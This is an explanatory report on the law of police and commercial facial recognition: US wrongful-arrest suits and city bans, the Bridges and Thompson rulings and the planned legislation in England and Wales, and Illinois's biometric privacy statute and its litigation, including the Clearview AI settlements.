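By June 2026, the ACLU had counted at least 15 people nationwide whom police wrongly arrested after relying on face matches, according to Hoodline's *AI Mix-Up in Jacksonville Beach Slaps Pinellas Sheriff With Wrong Arrest Lawsuit* (2026). The true number is probably higher, because suspects may never learn that police ran a face search. ACLU of Georgia's *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests* describes Kimberlee Williams, who spent six months in jail. The ACLU says Maryland police concealed the face search from the court when applying for a warrant.

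Robert Dillon, the Florida man whose lawsuit prompted the June count, spent a night in jail. His lawyers say officers left out licence-plate-reader records and McDonald's ordering records that pointed away from him. The defendants include the sheriff of Pinellas County, on the other side of the state, whose office runs a face-search system that police across Florida use. Responsibility is hard to assign when one agency runs the search and another makes the arrest.

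The harm can also outlast the criminal case. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a 38-year-old man whom Jacksonville officers wrongly arrested. The case cost him $45,000, and a court order separated him from his daughter for a time. A judge later ordered the record expunged, but a police report that should have been removed remained.

### The Osorio ruling

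Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud after a face search linked him to the crime. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the check. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

On 6 November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes his central holding that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also found good reason to believe that a magistrate would have refused the warrant if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio.

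Kilmer had claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a right that earlier law had clearly established. The defence is a serious obstacle in cases about new technology, because the first person harmed by a tool can seldom point to an earlier decision about it. Meredith rejected it at a stage of the lawsuit when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing, can raise it again when there is evidence to consider. A federal trial judge's decision does not bind other trial judges.

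Under the ruling, police can still run a face search without a warrant, for any crime, and use the result as a lead. The ruling does not settle how much corroboration an arrest requires, a question that mattered in Woodruff's lawsuit against the Detroit detective who had prepared her arrest warrant. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) ended that claim. The carjacking victim had picked Woodruff from a photo lineup, and Michigan Public (2025) reported the judge's view that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown a lack of probable cause. The lawyer planned to appeal.

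If a lineup pick counts as corroboration, a detective can satisfy Meredith's rule by showing a witness the person the software has chosen for resembling the suspect. Osorio's second argument, about what the detective left out, could cover more cases. It would apply to the warrant request in the Williams case, where police mentioned an identification but hid how weak it was.

Florence already had a policy that face matches were only leads, and many other forces in the state have the same rule on paper. The Kentucky League of Cities (2025) offers its members a model policy under which a face match does not by itself establish probable cause. A Reno officer apparently knew this too. According to a complaint described in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, he testified in January 2026 that an arrest based on a face match needed corroboration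 and that he had had none. A damages claim may give officers a stronger reason to follow the rule, though cities usually pay the damages on their behalf.

Criminal courts can also respond by excluding evidence. In January 2025 an Ohio judge threw out key evidence against Qeyeon Tolbert, whom Cleveland police had tied to a killing by running surveillance footage through Clearview AI. Prosecutors said they could not obtain a murder conviction without it, according to The Record's *Prosecutors say they can't obtain murder conviction after judge throws out evidence*. The case was still before the courts in April 2026, when NACDL (2026), an association of criminal defence lawyers, filed a brief. Excluding evidence gives police a strong reason to be careful, but unlike Osorio's lawsuit, which compensates an innocent person, it risks freeing someone who may be guilty.

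### What the city bans cover

Several cities did not wait for the courts and banned their own officials from using facial recognition. The Williams complaint counted at least 20 jurisdictions that had banned police use between 2019 and early 2023, including Minneapolis, Jackson in Mississippi, King County in Washington and the state of Vermont.

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first major US city to pass a ban. Its ordinance bars city departments from obtaining, keeping, accessing or using face recognition technology or information that comes from it. A department that receives such information without asking for it does not violate the ordinance if it records having received it. The ordinance does not cover private businesses or federal officers. The city had to amend it within months because the wording also covered city-issued phones that unlock with a face.

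Boston's ban of June 2020 defines face surveillance more broadly, to include any automated process that helps to identify or verify a person, or to capture information about them, from their face. It also forbids the city to make agreements with outsiders to obtain face surveillance, and it lets anyone seek a court order to stop a violation. Boston police may still use evidence from a face search in a specific investigation if no city official asked for the search. Police in Boston and San Francisco did not depend on the technology when the bans passed. Boston's police commissioner did not oppose the ban, and San Francisco's police were not using it.

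Portland, Oregon, went further in September 2020 by passing two ordinances. One covers city bureaus. The other, which took effect in January 2021, bars private businesses from using face recognition in places open to the public, such as shops, restaurants and hotels. It exempts phone unlocking and uses that other laws require. People can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per day of violation, whichever is greater. Illinois, by contrast, lets businesses collect face data if people consent.

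### Neighbouring forces and private cameras

Police who are barred from running face searches themselves have an incentive to ask other agencies to run them. *The Washington Post* reported in May 2024 that San Francisco police had asked outside agencies for face searches at least five times since the city's ban. A department spokesman said the requests had broken the ordinance and none had produced a match. Police in Austin, Texas, where the city council restricted the technology in 2020, had asked a neighbouring force for searches at least 13 times.

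Five requests over about five years is a small number for a city the size of San Francisco, but the count includes only requests that left a record. The exemption for unsolicited information makes the rule harder to enforce. In 2020 the *San Francisco Chronicle* described a gun case in which police circulated a suspect's picture to other agencies, and a regional intelligence centre ran a face search and sent back a possible name. The police said they had not asked for it. Circulating a bulletin to identify someone may produce the same result as requesting a search, because many of the agencies that receive it have the software.

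Private cameras can have the same effect without a police agency running the search. In New Orleans a non-profit called Project NOLA operates thousands of cameras on homes, bars and other private property. *The Washington Post* reported in May 2025 that more than 200 of them could recognise faces and that, for about two years, they had sent alerts to officers' phones when someone on a watchlist walked past. The alerts had contributed to at least 34 arrests. City law at the time let officers ask trained examiners at a state centre to search still images in specified serious cases, and required reports to the city council. The department's reports did not include the Project NOLA arrests. Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick suspended the alerts in April 2025 while the department examined whether they complied with the law.

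The network helped the police. When ten men escaped from the city's jail in May 2025, the network's cameras spotted some of them in the French Quarter, and officers caught one soon afterwards. But the city had in effect acquired live facial recognition without any public decision to do so. Portland's ordinance on businesses would cover a camera in a bar, though probably not one on a private house. San Francisco's ordinance would not restrict the bar's owner, but it would forbid the police to seek the results.

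### Reversals in New Orleans and Virginia

The New Orleans council prohibited facial recognition in December 2020, then voted 4–2 in July 2022, after a surge in murders, to let police use it to investigate violent crimes. *Politico* obtained records for roughly the first year and reported in October 2023 that police had run 15 searches, 14 of them on Black suspects. Nine searches found no match, three of the other six returned a wrong match, and only one search led to an arrest. These figures suggest that the repeal did little for public safety in its first year, although officers may have needed time to learn when to request a search.

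Virginia's first law, which took effect in July 2021, barred local police from buying or deploying facial recognition unless a state statute expressly authorised them to. Police could no longer rely on a general duty to investigate, and the proposed federal moratorium would place a similar limit on federal agencies. A law of July 2022 gave Virginia's police the authorisation and lists the permitted uses, which include identifying someone whom police reasonably suspect of any crime. It bars real-time tracking of people in public, and a match cannot by itself establish probable cause.

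The Virginia law also requires software that has shown at least 98% true positives in federal testing, with little variation between demographic groups. A high true positive rate means that the software seldom misses someone who is in the database, but it does not limit false matches, the error that put Robert Williams in jail.

### Warrants and limits to serious crimes

Most states that have legislated on police face searches regulate them rather than ban them. At least 15 states restrict or regulate the technology, according to BridgeDetroit. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026), a law review article that argues for face-search warrants, distinguishes state laws that require probable cause from those that limit searches to serious or violent crime.

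Montana's 2023 law generally requires police to get a warrant before a facial recognition search and limits searches to serious crimes. Massachusetts requires a court order, but police need to show only that the information would be relevant to an investigation, which is easier than showing probable cause. Maine generally bans official use but lets police search without a judge's approval when they have probable cause to believe that the unknown person in a picture committed a serious crime. Washington State requires a warrant mainly for continuing surveillance and real-time identification, so police usually don't need one to search a single still image. Maryland's 2024 law limits searches to listed crimes and requires independent evidence before an arrest, but it does not require a warrant, although BridgeDetroit describes Maryland as a warrant state.

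A warrant before the search would probably not have protected Williams. The judge would have asked whether the person in the picture had committed a crime, and the video plainly showed a theft. Warrants are better at preventing police from identifying protesters or passers-by who have done nothing wrong. A serious-crime rule would have helped Williams, because shoplifting would not qualify, and would probably have helped Osorio too. The independent-evidence rule would have helped both, and it is the only one of the three that would also protect a murder suspect from a false match.

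### The surviving bans and their effects

The ordinances in San Francisco, Boston, Portland, Minneapolis and King County appear to remain in force. Vermont's ban is also still in force, with an exception for investigations into the sexual exploitation of children. California's statewide ban on face recognition in police body cameras expired at the start of 2023 because legislators had given it an end date and did not renew it. None of these laws limits what federal agencies do within a city.

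No published study appears to have measured how a ban affects police use of facial recognition or crime. The closest evidence is a 2024 study of adoption in the journal *Cities*, in which Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues compared 268 US cities between 1997 and 2020. They found that adopting the technology was associated with lower rates of homicide and other serious violence, with no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent crime. An earlier paper by several of the same researchers linked the technology to wider racial gaps in arrests overall. Cities that buy the software may also spend more on other kinds of policing, which makes it hard to attribute lower crime to the software.

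Even a sound estimate of the effects of adoption would not show the effect of a ban, because police in a city with a ban may still have a neighbouring force run searches for them. Measuring a ban's effect would require counts of all searches, including those other agencies run for a department. Detroit reports both kinds of search to its police commissioners every month, but few other departments publish anything comparable.

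## Live facial recognition by police in England and Wales

Detroit's settlement bars its police from using live facial recognition, but London's police use it several times a week. No Act of Parliament expressly gives them this power. Judges have reviewed the practice in two major cases, and in November 2026 the government announced that it would legislate.

### The common law power and its limits

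Police in England and Wales have a common law duty (one developed by judges, not set by statute) to prevent and detect crime. Under this duty, they can take the steps they think necessary, including photographing people and keeping and using the photographs. In 2019 the High Court held that this power covers live facial recognition. Police need a specific statute only for "intrusive" methods, such as entering a home or taking fingerprints or a DNA swab, and the judges reasoned that a street camera involves no physical entry, contact or force.

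A face template identifies a person much as a fingerprint does, and a camera can collect thousands without anyone's cooperation. If the test for how much legal authority police need is physical intrusion alone, techniques that are easier to use on a crowd will need less authority. The claimants in both major cases later accepted that the police had the power, so the Court of Appeal has not ruled on that test.

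Several general statutes limit police use of live facial recognition. The Human Rights Act 1998 lets people rely on the European Convention on Human Rights in British courts, including its requirement that any interference with private life be "in accordance with the law". Under the Data Protection Act 2018, police may process biometric data to identify someone only if this is strictly necessary for law enforcement and the force has a suitable policy document. The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. Chief officers must also take account of a government code of practice on surveillance cameras, though breaching it does not in itself make anyone liable.

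Parliament wrote none of these Acts specifically for facial recognition, and police forces fill in the detail with their own policies. The courts accept that a published policy can form part of the "law" that human rights law requires, so a force can write some of the rules that make its own conduct lawful.

### Bridges and the two gaps

South Wales Police began a trial of live facial recognition in 2017. By April 2019 the force had used it about 50 times at large public events and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. It mounted the cameras on vans and poles, and its watchlists usually held 400 to 800 people. The software almost immediately deleted the data of anyone it did not match.

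Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, challenged two of these deployments with support from the campaign group Liberty. On 21 December 2017 the police parked a van in a busy shopping street with watchlists of 919 people, including, in effect, every crime suspect in the force's area. The software produced ten possible matches, eight of them correct, and officers made two arrests. In March 2018 the police pointed cameras at the entrance to a defence exhibition where Bridges was protesting. The software identified a woman who had made a false bomb report at the previous year's event, but officers took no action against her.

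Because the system deletes unmatched faces, the police could not check whether it had ever scanned Bridges. They accepted his account for practical reasons and did not dispute his right to sue. A US federal court might well have dismissed his case for lack of standing.

The High Court ruled for South Wales Police in 2019, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal allowed Bridges's appeal on three of five grounds (*R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, 2020). The barrister Hugh Tomlinson (2020) described it as the first successful legal challenge to live facial recognition.

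The judges accepted that the more intrusive a power is, the more precise the law behind it must be. They placed live facial recognition between keeping photographs and notes about protesters, which needs little detailed regulation, and keeping people's DNA. The technology was new, it processed sensitive data automatically, and nearly everyone it scanned was of no interest to the police.

The force's rules did not adequately limit who could go on a watchlist or where the cameras could go. One document allowed the police to list suspects, people wanted on warrants, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The judges thought that the last category could cover anyone who interested the police. Another of the force's documents omitted that category. The documents described the kinds of event that the police had attended, from concerts to indoor arenas, but set no rule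 for choosing locations. The judges suggested that adequate rules on who could be listed might also settle where the cameras could go, since police would normally put cameras where they had reason to expect people on the list.

The court held that local policies could fill both gaps without a statute, provided the force published them. It declined to say what the policies should contain, though it wanted them to require the automatic deletion of unmatched faces.

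Bridges lost on proportionality, or whether the benefits of the two deployments justified the intrusion. His lawyers argued that the court should weigh the effect on everyone the cameras had scanned. The judges answered that the effect on each person was negligible and did not carry more weight because others were affected too. If that is right, scanning three million people is hardly more difficult to justify than scanning three thousand. But the court had already found the deployments unlawful and did not need to decide the point. It also said that a challenge to a general policy, rather than to two particular deployments, might require judges to consider everyone affected.

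The court ruled against the force on its data protection impact assessment, which the 2018 Act requires before high-risk processing. This followed from the main ruling, because the force had assumed in the assessment that it was complying with Article 8 and so did not address the risks from the two gaps.

The Court of Appeal also found that the force had breached its equality duty. Research had shown that some facial recognition software makes more mistakes with women and people from ethnic minorities. The High Court had rejected the claim because there was no evidence that this product did so. The Court of Appeal held that the duty concerns process, so the force had to make reasonable enquiries of its own. It had never done so, and the manufacturer had kept the details of its training data confidential. The police also argued that an officer checks every match before anyone acts on it, but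 the judges noted that people make mistakes too, especially when identifying strangers. In effect, a general equality law that does not mention software required the police to find out whether an algorithm was biased before relying on it.

### The stop at London Bridge and the Met's new policy

The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, began using live facial recognition routinely in January 2020. On 23 February 2024 its cameras near London Bridge scanned Shaun Thompson, a Black volunteer with a group that tries to keep young people out of violence. The software matched him to his brother, who was wanted for breach of bail after being accused of seriously injuring Thompson. Officers stopped Thompson and questioned him even though they doubted that he was the wanted man, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. They let him go after checking his brother's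 police record, and he confirmed his identity with a picture of his passport on his phone.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, sued the Met in May 2024. The Met had already decided in March to review its policy. In June it accepted that parts of the policy were unclear and might seem more permissive than it intended, and in September it published a replacement. The claimants then dropped their case against the old policy in return for a payment to Thompson, and continued against the new one. As a result, no court ruled on the policy under which officers stopped him.

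The new policy allows live facial recognition for three purposes:

- **Hotspots.** The police may look for suspects in a small area, about 300 to 500 metres across, where the crime rate or the rate at which crime is rising is in the top quarter for that part of London. They may also look for missing people in places where they are likely to be.
- **Protective security.** The police may use cameras to protect critical national infrastructure, such as Heathrow Airport, or a public event when intelligence points to a threat to safety. They used them at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025.
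- **Specific intelligence.** The police may go to a place where they have information that a particular person who qualifies for a watchlist is likely to be.

Each use has its own rules about who may go on the watchlist. At a crime hotspot, the watchlist is limited to people suspected of the kinds of crime common there, suspects in serious crimes, people wanted by the courts, and some people subject to court orders or public protection arrangements. Each deployment needs approval from an authorising officer, who must refuse it if it would be disproportionate. An alert alone does not justify an arrest, a search or detention.

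### Why the High Court upheld it

The claimants argued that the hotspot rule let the police put cameras in almost any busy part of London. The rule is broad. A place qualifies if it is in the top quarter on either of two measures, so on the wording alone up to half of the small areas in a police district could qualify. The police may also put cameras on access routes up to about 300 metres away. The claimants commissioned Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, to analyse the rule's geographical reach. The judges refused to admit his analysis because a judicial review decides questions of law.

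On 21 April 2026, judges Holgate and Farbey dismissed the claim in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026). They held that a broad discretion can satisfy the European test as long as rules prevent arbitrary decisions, meaning decisions based on an officer's whim or malice. Earlier case law had condemned a power that let officers stop and search people on a hunch. The Met's policy tied each deployment to a permitted purpose, a type of watchlist, a type of location and a written assessment of proportionality. The claimants objected that officers could identify a hotspot partly from "operational experience". The judges read that phrase as the Met's collective knowledge of policing in London, applied to a specific question about crime rates.

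The judges' reasoning is less convincing on the link between the watchlist and the location. The claimants pointed out that someone who lived and offended in south-west London could be on a watchlist used in the north-east. The Met's barrister accepted that three of the five categories for crime hotspots, including people wanted by the courts, did not have to be linked to the place. The judges replied that if a watchlist could be used to locate some people, adding other names meant "no more or less intrusion" for innocent passers-by.

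That is hard to reconcile with other figures in the same judgment. The National Physical Laboratory tested the Met's software in 2023 and found that it falsely matched about one passer-by in 60,000 when the watchlist held 1,000 people, and one in 6,000 when it held 10,000. The Met's lists in 2023 and 2024 held about 10,000 to 17,000 names.

False alerts have become rare. They made up 2.1% of alerts between January and early September 2024. The Met raised its matching threshold in July 2024, and from the start of 2025 to 10 October there were only 12 false alerts, four of which led to no contact with the person. However, the number of false alerts depends on this threshold, which no statute sets.

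### What the claimants did not argue

Holgate and Farbey stressed that they were not deciding whether live facial recognition is good policing. They did not decide whether it is proportionate, because the claimants did not argue that it was disproportionate. The claimants also made no claim under the equality duty, although that duty had helped Bridges to win. They probably concentrated on the limits to police discretion because Bridges had won on that ground and lost on proportionality. This was reasonable, but it meant that a defeat would leave the main objections to the technology undecided.

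William Page, a legal academic at Birmingham Law School, made this criticism on the law blog Inforrm. He noted that the judges had not considered whether the Met's use was necessary. He also thought the claimants had missed an opportunity on discrimination, because they had only "faintly asserted", in the judges' words, that police might place cameras disproportionately in areas where ethnic minorities live. The judges accepted that the Met might have used the same watchlist in different places, but said this concerned how officers applied the policy, not whether the policy was lawful. They declined to consider permanent cameras, such as those in Croydon, south London, because that would be speculation. Page argued that the policy would need amending as such cameras spread.

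The discrimination question needed a fuller hearing. The claimants did not challenge evidence that the laboratory had found no statistically significant differences in accuracy by race or gender. But the Met's annual report for the year to September 2025 recorded ten false alerts, eight of which involved Black people. Ten cases are too few to show that the software is biased, and the proportion also depends on where the police put the cameras and who walked past. A court would need evidence on both matters, which nobody presented.

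The Met's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, called the ruling "a significant and important victory for public safety", according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. Thompson said he intended to appeal.

### Clearer rules and wider use

According to the same annual report, the Met deployed live facial recognition 203 times in the year to September 2025, scanned more than 3.1 million faces and made 962 arrests. It scanned about six times as many faces as South Wales Police did in the whole trial that Bridges challenged. There was about one arrest for every 3,300 scans and one false alert for every 315,000. In London, the old complaint that the software is usually wrong is now much weaker, but the complaint that it scans enormous numbers of innocent people is stronger.

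The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that a pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon from October 2025 to March 2026 led to 173 arrests, and that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year. Without a comparison with similar places that had no cameras, this does not show that the cameras reduced crime. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching their restrictions. The other 79 were also correctly matched, so a low false-alert rate does not mean that most stops uncover an offence. The government is spending £11 million to triple the number of facial recognition vans.

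The litigation probably helped this expansion. *Bridges* showed police forces what their policies lacked, the Met wrote a policy that included the missing elements, and the High Court's approval removed much of the legal risk of using the cameras more often. The courts never required Parliament to vote on police use of the technology.

The Met's policy still gives people more protection than an internal rule would in the United States. The US Department of Homeland Security rescinded its facial recognition directive in 2025 and continued to scan faces. The Met can relax its policy, but if it withdrew it without a replacement, it would again have the gaps that made the South Wales deployments unlawful.

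### The government's plan to legislate

The government consulted on a new legal framework between December 2025 and February 2026. The Home Office published the government's response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), on 4 November, about six months after the Met's victory. It commits the government to a statute that would cover facial recognition and similar technologies and apply to other public bodies as well as the police. In its announcement that day, the Home Office called the existing rules a "vast patchwork" that needed replacing with clear and consistent laws.

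The statute would give the police specific powers as well as duties, and one of its stated aims is to help forces adopt new surveillance technologies. Critics of live facial recognition might therefore get better safeguards but lose the argument that Parliament never approved it.

The proposed limit on location may turn out to be the most important, but it will achieve little unless Parliament words it more strictly. Police could use the technology only when officers believe that wanted people could be present in an area. That is a low standard, because an officer could reasonably believe that at least one person on a list of 10,000 might pass through almost any busy street in London. In 2019 Bridges's lawyers asked for a similar rule, requiring a reasonable suspicion or real probability that the people police sought were there, but neither the High Court nor the Court of Appeal thought that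 the law required it. The Met's current hotspot rule depends on local crime figures and does not require officers to expect particular people.

A new independent body would take over the existing oversight functions, monitor compliance and enforce standards. In extreme cases it could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using a technology. At present, enforcement falls to the Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection, or to individuals like Bridges who are willing to sue. The government also plans compulsory independent testing for bias, a legal code of practice for the police and a separate code for businesses such as shops. Compulsory testing would turn the Court of Appeal's reading of the equality duty into an explicit rule.

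The EU's AI Act goes further by banning police from using real-time identification in public places, with exceptions. The British plan would regulate the practice, which continues to expand.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who advises on police use of these technologies, welcomed the plan on 17 November. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he wrote that the live deployments he had recently observed differed between forces, a predictable result of letting each force write its own policy. He also listed what the government had not explained, including how the law would define necessity and proportionality, which safeguards would be in the Act and which only in the code, how anyone would enforce the rules against businesses, and whether the new body would have enough money. The choice between the Act and the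 code matters because ministers can usually change a code more easily than an Act. The government intends to put the framework in its Police Reform Bill, which it had not yet introduced when Webster wrote.

### Immigration enforcement

The Home Office, which is writing the new framework, has also published a policy on its own use of live facial recognition. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) describes documents that set out the technology's use, with safeguards, for administrative immigration enforcement. In such cases, officials take action other than criminal prosecution against people who have no right to be in the country. Big Brother Watch has criticised the expansion.

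The court rulings on police use do not settle whether immigration officials can lawfully use live facial recognition. The rulings were based on the police's common law duty to prevent and detect crime, which does not obviously extend to officials enforcing administrative rules. The Home Office would need to rely on its immigration powers, and a court would have to decide whether those cover scanning everyone in a street.

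Kaelynn Narita of the3million, a group that represents EU citizens in the UK, warned that errors in official records could wrongly flag people. The software could then identify someone correctly and still lead officers to a person with the right to live in the country. Raising the matching threshold would not prevent this, and an officer who compared the two photographs would see a correct match. The laboratory tests that reassured the High Court measured only whether the software recognised the right face.

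## Illinois's biometric privacy law and private lawsuits

Illinois has had binding rules for shops and other businesses that use facial recognition since October 2008, when its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) took effect. Britain is only now planning a code for them. Pay By Touch, which let shoppers pay with a fingerprint, had recently gone bankrupt, and Illinois legislators worried about who might buy its customers' data. They wrote a statute specifically for biometric data and gave the people whose data companies collect the right to enforce it in court.

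Few people used the right to sue at first. Since 2015, lawyers have filed thousands of class actions, mostly against employers that scan their workers' fingerprints, faces or voices, according to Beecher Local's *IL biometrics privacy reforms apply to past cases, too*.

### What the Act requires and whom it exempts

Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) covers fingerprints, voiceprints, scans of the retina or iris, scans of hand or face geometry, and any information based on these that a company uses to identify someone. Before collecting any of it, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, and must obtain a written release. The company must also publish a retention schedule and destroy the data once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. The company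 generally needs consent to pass the data on, and it may not sell or otherwise profit from the data.

These rules do not ban collection. An employer may make the release a condition of employment, so a worker who objects to a fingerprint clock may have to find another job. Since 2024, an electronic signature on the release has been enough.

The Act gives any "person aggrieved by a violation" a private right of action. A successful plaintiff may recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or actual damages if higher. The court may also award legal fees and issue an injunction. The fixed sums matter because the harm from an unauthorised fingerprint scan is hard to measure in money, and the fee awards give lawyers a reason to take cases that no regulator has noticed.

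The Act applies only to private entities, not to state and local agencies or the Illinois courts. It therefore doesn't restrict police face searches or cover the federal agents who scanned people's faces in Illinois in 2025. It also excludes photographs themselves, information from patients in a health care setting, financial institutions that a federal privacy law covers, and contractors "when working for" a state agency or local government.

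Truck drivers sued the railway company Union Pacific for scanning their fingerprints, and the company invoked BIPA's exemption for government contractors because it held contracts with Metra, Chicago's commuter railway, and other public bodies. On its reading, a company with any active government contract could ignore BIPA in the rest of its business. On 30 September 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, held that the exemption protects only conduct "in the course of" government work, as Bilyk (2026) reports in *Truck drivers’ class action against Union Pacific proceeds*. An Illinois appellate panel had reached the same view in April, as Wood (2026) reports in *Illinois Panel Limits BIPA Exemption For Gov't Contractors*. The trial judge in the Union Pacific case had left open whether federal contracts count, as Midpage's *Ernest Payton, et al. v. Union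 Pacific Railroad Company* (2025) records.

The exemption for financial institutions is broader than the one for government contractors. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit ruled for a company that had supplied voice-identification technology to a customer's financial planning firm, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary, *Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc* (2026). The difference may come from the wording, since the Act does not apply to financial institutions "in any manner" but exempts government contractors only while they do government work.

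### How the courts made it powerful

In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a mother sued a theme park that had taken her 14-year-old son's thumbprint for a season pass without the required notice or consent. The park argued that he had suffered no harm. The Illinois Supreme Court held unanimously that a plaintiff can sue over a violation of the Act without showing any further injury. The judges reasoned that the Act is meant to prevent misuse, and that making people wait to sue until their fingerprints had been misused would undermine that purpose.

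Federal courts still required a concrete injury. *Patel v. Facebook* (2019) concerned a feature that compared faces in uploaded photos with stored templates and suggested whom to tag. The federal appeals court for the western states held that creating a face template without consent invades a privacy interest concrete enough for standing. Facebook's users also had an advantage over people who suspect secret surveillance, because they could see from the tag suggestions that the software was in use. Facebook offered $550 million to settle, then raised its offer to $650 million after the trial judge doubted that the first was enough. The judge approved the settlement in 2021, and people who filed claims received about $400 each.

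The first BIPA case to reach a jury ended in October 2022 with a verdict against the railway BNSF. Jurors found 45,600 reckless or intentional violations, one for each driver whose fingerprints the company had collected. At $5,000 per violation, damages came to $228 million. The judge later ordered a new trial on damages, and the parties settled for $75 million.

The Illinois Supreme Court's 4–3 decision in *Cothron v. White Castle* in February 2023 alarmed businesses the most. A manager at the hamburger chain had scanned her finger for years to open her pay records. White Castle argued that her claim had arisen with the first scan, so she had sued too late. The court held that a new claim arises with every scan and every disclosure. Earlier that month, it had given people five years to bring any claim under the Act. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about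 9,500 workers.

The majority replied that judges do not have to award damages. It found no sign that legislators wanted awards that would cause "the financial destruction of a business" (Jackson Lewis, *BIPA Cases*), and it asked the legislature to clarify the matter. When the court declined to rehear the case in July 2023, three justices dissented, writing that counting every scan "threatens the survival of businesses in Illinois" (Larson and Zagger, *Illinois Supreme Court Declines to Reconsider Privacy Act Per-Scan Damages*). The majority's reply gave limited reassurance to a company deciding whether to settle, because the company could not know how a trial judge would use that discretion.

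### Counting scans or counting people

An employer whose 100 workers each scan a finger when they arrive and when they leave, 250 days a year, collects 50,000 scans. If the workers haven't signed a release, the employer could owe $50 million for that year at $1,000 per scan, or $100,000 at $1,000 per person.

The first figure is 500 times the second because each worker scans 500 times a year. Over five years with the same workforce, the per-scan total would reach $250 million, while the per-person total would stay at $100,000. ArentFox Schiff's *Damages-Limiting Amendment to BIPA Applies Retroactively* describes one per-scan claim, in which a man who said his employer had collected his fingerprint 1,500 times sought $7.5 million for himself, or $5,000 per scan.

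The legislature amended the Act on 2 August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method now commits one violation, and that person can recover at most once for it. The same limit applies to repeated disclosures to the same recipient. The employer in the example could still owe each worker two payments, or $200,000 in all, if it had also sent the fingerprints without consent to the firm that runs its time clocks.

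This change helps employers much more than it helps technology companies with many customers. An app that unlawfully scans the faces of a million Illinois residents once each could owe $1 billion whether damages are counted per scan or per person. The BNSF jury also counted each driver only once.

The amendment did not specify whether it applied to pending lawsuits, and plaintiffs' lawyers filed a surge of cases between the bill's passage and the governor's signature. In *Clay v. Union Pacific*, decided on 1 April 2026, the Seventh Circuit held that the amendment applies to pending cases, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups had urged in a brief. Illinois law generally applies changes in remedies to pending cases, but not changes in people's rights and duties. Chief Judge Michael Brennan reasoned that the amendment changed only the available damages, not companies'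 duties. Judges could already choose to award no damages, so plaintiffs had never been guaranteed any.

Trial judges in the three cases on appeal had ruled the other way, and the amendment's text gives their view some support because it redefines what counts as a "single violation". If each scan was a separate violation when it happened, a law that treats 1,500 violations as one arguably does more than adjust the remedy.

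The Illinois Supreme Court has final authority over the meaning of Illinois statutes, and it does not appear to have ruled on this question by early December 2026. The Seventh Circuit could only predict its answer. Even so, experts expected the Seventh Circuit's ruling to reduce settlements, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026).

The decision may also send some cases to Illinois courts, which are not bound by *Clay*. A class action under state law usually needs more than $5 million at stake to stay in federal court. The 100 workers in the example could claim only $500,000 even at $5,000 each, so a federal judge might have to return their case to state court. The suits have continued, and a federal judge has granted class status in a case against Universal Intermodal, one of the employers in *Clay* (Law360's *Universal Trucker Gets Class OK In Ill. Biometric Privacy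 Row*).

### Clearview AI's two settlements

Clearview AI copies its photos from websites and could not realistically get written releases from the people in them, so it would have to exclude Illinois residents to comply fully with BIPA.

The ACLU and several community groups sued Clearview in an Illinois court in 2020. Clearview argued that the First Amendment protected its collection of faceprints from public photos, and in 2021 the judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground. The ACLU of Illinois said the ruling sent "a strong message to lawmakers across the country" that they could protect privacy without violating the First Amendment. One trial judge's ruling doesn't carry that much authority, but a law that requires consent for a specific use of public data had survived a serious free-speech challenge.

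Clearview settled in May 2022. It accepted a permanent nationwide ban on giving private parties access to its database except in compliance with BIPA. It also agreed not to sell access to state or local agencies in Illinois, including the police, for five years, until May 2027. BIPA might not have required this restriction, since it exempts contractors when they work for such agencies. Illinois residents can opt out of search results, but they have to send Clearview a photo to do so.

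The settlement left Clearview's core business intact, since the company kept its database, continued collecting photos, and could still sell to federal agencies and to police forces outside Illinois. Judge David Hamilton (2026) wrote in *In re Clearview AI*, a Seventh Circuit opinion on a second settlement, that the company's customers now include only government agencies and their contractors. European regulators have fined Clearview for the same kind of photo collection.

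The second settlement came from lawsuits by individuals, which a federal court in Chicago had combined into one class action. Clearview could not afford a large payment, and a retired judge who mediated thought a trial might use up its assets. The lawyers therefore agreed that the class would receive the value of a 23% stake in Clearview if the company went public or was taken over. Alternatively, a court-appointed official could demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's approval, but only by the end of September 2027. The settlement placed no new limits on what Clearview could do.

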